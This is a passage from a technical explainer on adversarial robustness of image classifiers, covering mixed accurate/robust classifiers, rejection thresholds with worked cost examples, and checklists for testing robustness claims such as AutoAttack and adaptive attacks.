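In other domains, larger models may take less computation to defend relative to their size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines adversarial training of text classifiers and measures the computation needed to push an attack's success rate below 10%. This computation grew roughly as model size to the power 0.35 for film reviews and 0.40 for a password-matching task. A model ten times as large would need only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation, though the uncertainty is wide. No model reached the target when trained against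 a weaker attack that picks random words.

Another option is to spend more computation on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this has worked poorly against attacks on images, but presents early evidence that it could help models that have already had adversarial training. If so, it would supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

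Developers can also keep an ordinary network for its accuracy and combine it with a robust one. In the simplest version, the mixture gives class k the score

(1 − α)aₖ(x) + αrₖ(x)

where aₖ and rₖ are the probabilities from the accurate and the robust classifier, and α is a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, under every permitted attack, the robust classifier gives the correct class a probability at least m higher than any other class. In the worst case, the accurate classifier puts all its probability on one wrong class. The correct class then leads in the mixture by at least αm − (1 − α), which is positive if

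m > (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.8, the robust classifier needs a lead of more than 0.25 to keep the mixture correct when an attacker has completely fooled the other network. If its lead under attack is 0.5, the correct class still leads by at least 0.2 in the mixture.

The accurate network can still correct the robust one on clean images. For example, if the robust classifier gives a picture of a dog 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", and the accurate one gives it 0.01 and 0.99, a mixture with weights of 0.8 on the robust classifier and 0.2 on the accurate one favours "dog" by 0.2 × 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.116. Mixing therefore works best if the robust classifier has high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong. If its lead for the right class under attack is only 0.1, an attack that fools the accurate network can make the mixture wrong too.

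Among the 98 ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that a mixed classifier lost the least clean accuracy, scoring 4.3 points below the best ordinary network. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, a table of published results, lists a mixed classifier with 95.2% clean accuracy and 68.1% under AutoAttack. The single transformer from Wu and colleagues is better on both measures, so mixing is no longer clearly the best way to get high clean accuracy. Mixing is still useful to developers who already have two trained networks and lack the resources to train a better one, although every prediction requires running both.

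A kernel machine could serve as the robust classifier alongside an accurate network once its scores are converted into probabilities. However, it would often misclassify clean photographs, and the network could correct those errors only where the kernel machine's two highest class probabilities were close.

### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also reject inputs that lie far from its training data and pass them to a person. If an error is 10 times as bad as a refusal, refusing is better whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 10. An attacker may then try to cause refusals instead of errors.

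The earlier template example shows how the two aims are related. A digit lies at distance 6 from its own template and 10 from the nearest template of another class, so without rejection no move shorter than 2 can change its label. Now suppose the classifier rejects every input more than 7 away from every template.

- The attacker can force a refusal by moving the digit slightly more than 1 directly away from its own template, if no other template is close enough to accept it.
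- To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker must bring the digit within 7 of another class's template, which takes a move of at least 3.

Rejection has raised the safe distance against wrong labels from 2 to 3, but lowered the distance within which the classifier is sure to answer correctly from 2 to 1. For any threshold T between 6 and 8, these distances are 10 − T and T − 6. They always add up to 4, so any distance gained against errors by tightening the threshold is lost against forced refusals.

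Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are compared with refusals. Suppose a classifier without rejection mislabels 5% of clean inputs, while one with rejection refuses 8% and mislabels 1%. An attacker controls 200 of 1,000 inputs and tries to cause errors. Every attack succeeds against the classifier without rejection, while the classifier with rejection refuses half of the attacked inputs and mislabels the rest.

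| Situation | Cost without rejection | Cost with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 errors: 500 | 10 errors, 80 refusals: 180 |
| Attacker causes errors | 240 errors: 2,400 | 108 errors, 164 refusals: 1,244 |
| Attacker tries to force refusals | 50 errors: 500 | 8 errors, 264 refusals: 344 |

Forced refusals nearly double the rejecting classifier's total penalty, from 180 to 344, but this is still lower than the other classifier's. If each refusal carries a penalty of 5 instead of 1, both classifiers total 500 without an attack, but forced refusals raise the rejecting classifier's total to 1,400. Rejection is therefore better suited to a bank, where a clerk can read an unclear cheque, than to a vehicle that has to brake whenever its classifier refuses.

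Each refusal may also do more harm as the number of refusals rises. If the clerks can read only 100 cheques a day, an attacker who forces 200 refusals delays the genuine cases too. Developers should therefore count the inputs that the classifier labels correctly, labels wrongly and refuses, once under an attack designed to cause errors and once under one designed to cause refusals.

### Testing a claim of robustness

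A fair comparison starts with matched clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs. Testers can tune two classifiers until they are about equally accurate, or compare them only on inputs that both label correctly. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* counts a defence as successful only if accuracy before the attack stays within 2 points of its starting value. Bunzel recommends publishing the clean accuracy of an ordinary network alongside that of the robust one, so that readers can see how much accuracy was given up for robustness.

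The attack must also fit the classifier. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist from 2019 by Carlini and colleagues, which asks testers to adapt attacks to the defence, use several different kinds and verify that each has converged. An attack has converged when more steps no longer find more errors. AutoAttack meets part of this list by running four attacks with fixed settings:

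- One raises the loss, adjusting its step size as it goes.
- Another works in a similar way but aims for particular wrong classes.
- A third looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
- The last, called Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and uses only the classifier's outputs.

*Auto-ART* reports that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and often found robust accuracies over 10 points lower than the published ones. But a fixed set of attacks can miss the weaknesses of an unusual design. The leaders in all four RobustBench categories above use MeanSparse, which replaces features close to their average with that average. MeanSparse has zero slope near the average, so a careful tester would also try an attack that ignores MeanSparse when computing gradients. For a narrow Gaussian kernel, an adapted attack would use the logarithms of the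 similarities, as Han and Rubinstein's did.

Networks with random outputs need careful testing, because an attack that gets a different output each time may follow noise. HyperAI lists one such network with 82.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, well above the best figure on RobustBench. A tester should average the outputs over many runs before computing each gradient, and check whether the accuracy drops.

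Query-only attacks can reveal gradient masking only if they are strong enough. To check this, testers can run the same attack, with the same number of queries, on a similar classifier known to be fragile. If that classifier's accuracy stays high, the attack's failure against the defended classifier is weak evidence of robustness.

Testing at several perturbation budgets makes failed attacks easier to spot. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), adversarially trained networks of one design kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing. If accuracy levels off far above guessing as the budget grows, the attack has probably stopped working. Accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would also be suspicious, because people do no better.

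A classifier that is robust to changes measured in one norm may not be robust to other changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes fell to about 5% when an attacker could freely alter any 20 of the 1,024 pixels. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack in which accuracy under the worst attack was below that of random guessing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifts in hue and saturation alone cut a convolutional network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 10%.

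Yadav and colleagues tested their image classifiers only with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and suggest trying changes of shape and colour next. For a similarity-based classifier, small shifts are an obvious test. An attacker who can move an image by up to 3 pixels in each direction has only 49 possible positions, so a tester can try them all and measure robustness to these shifts exactly.
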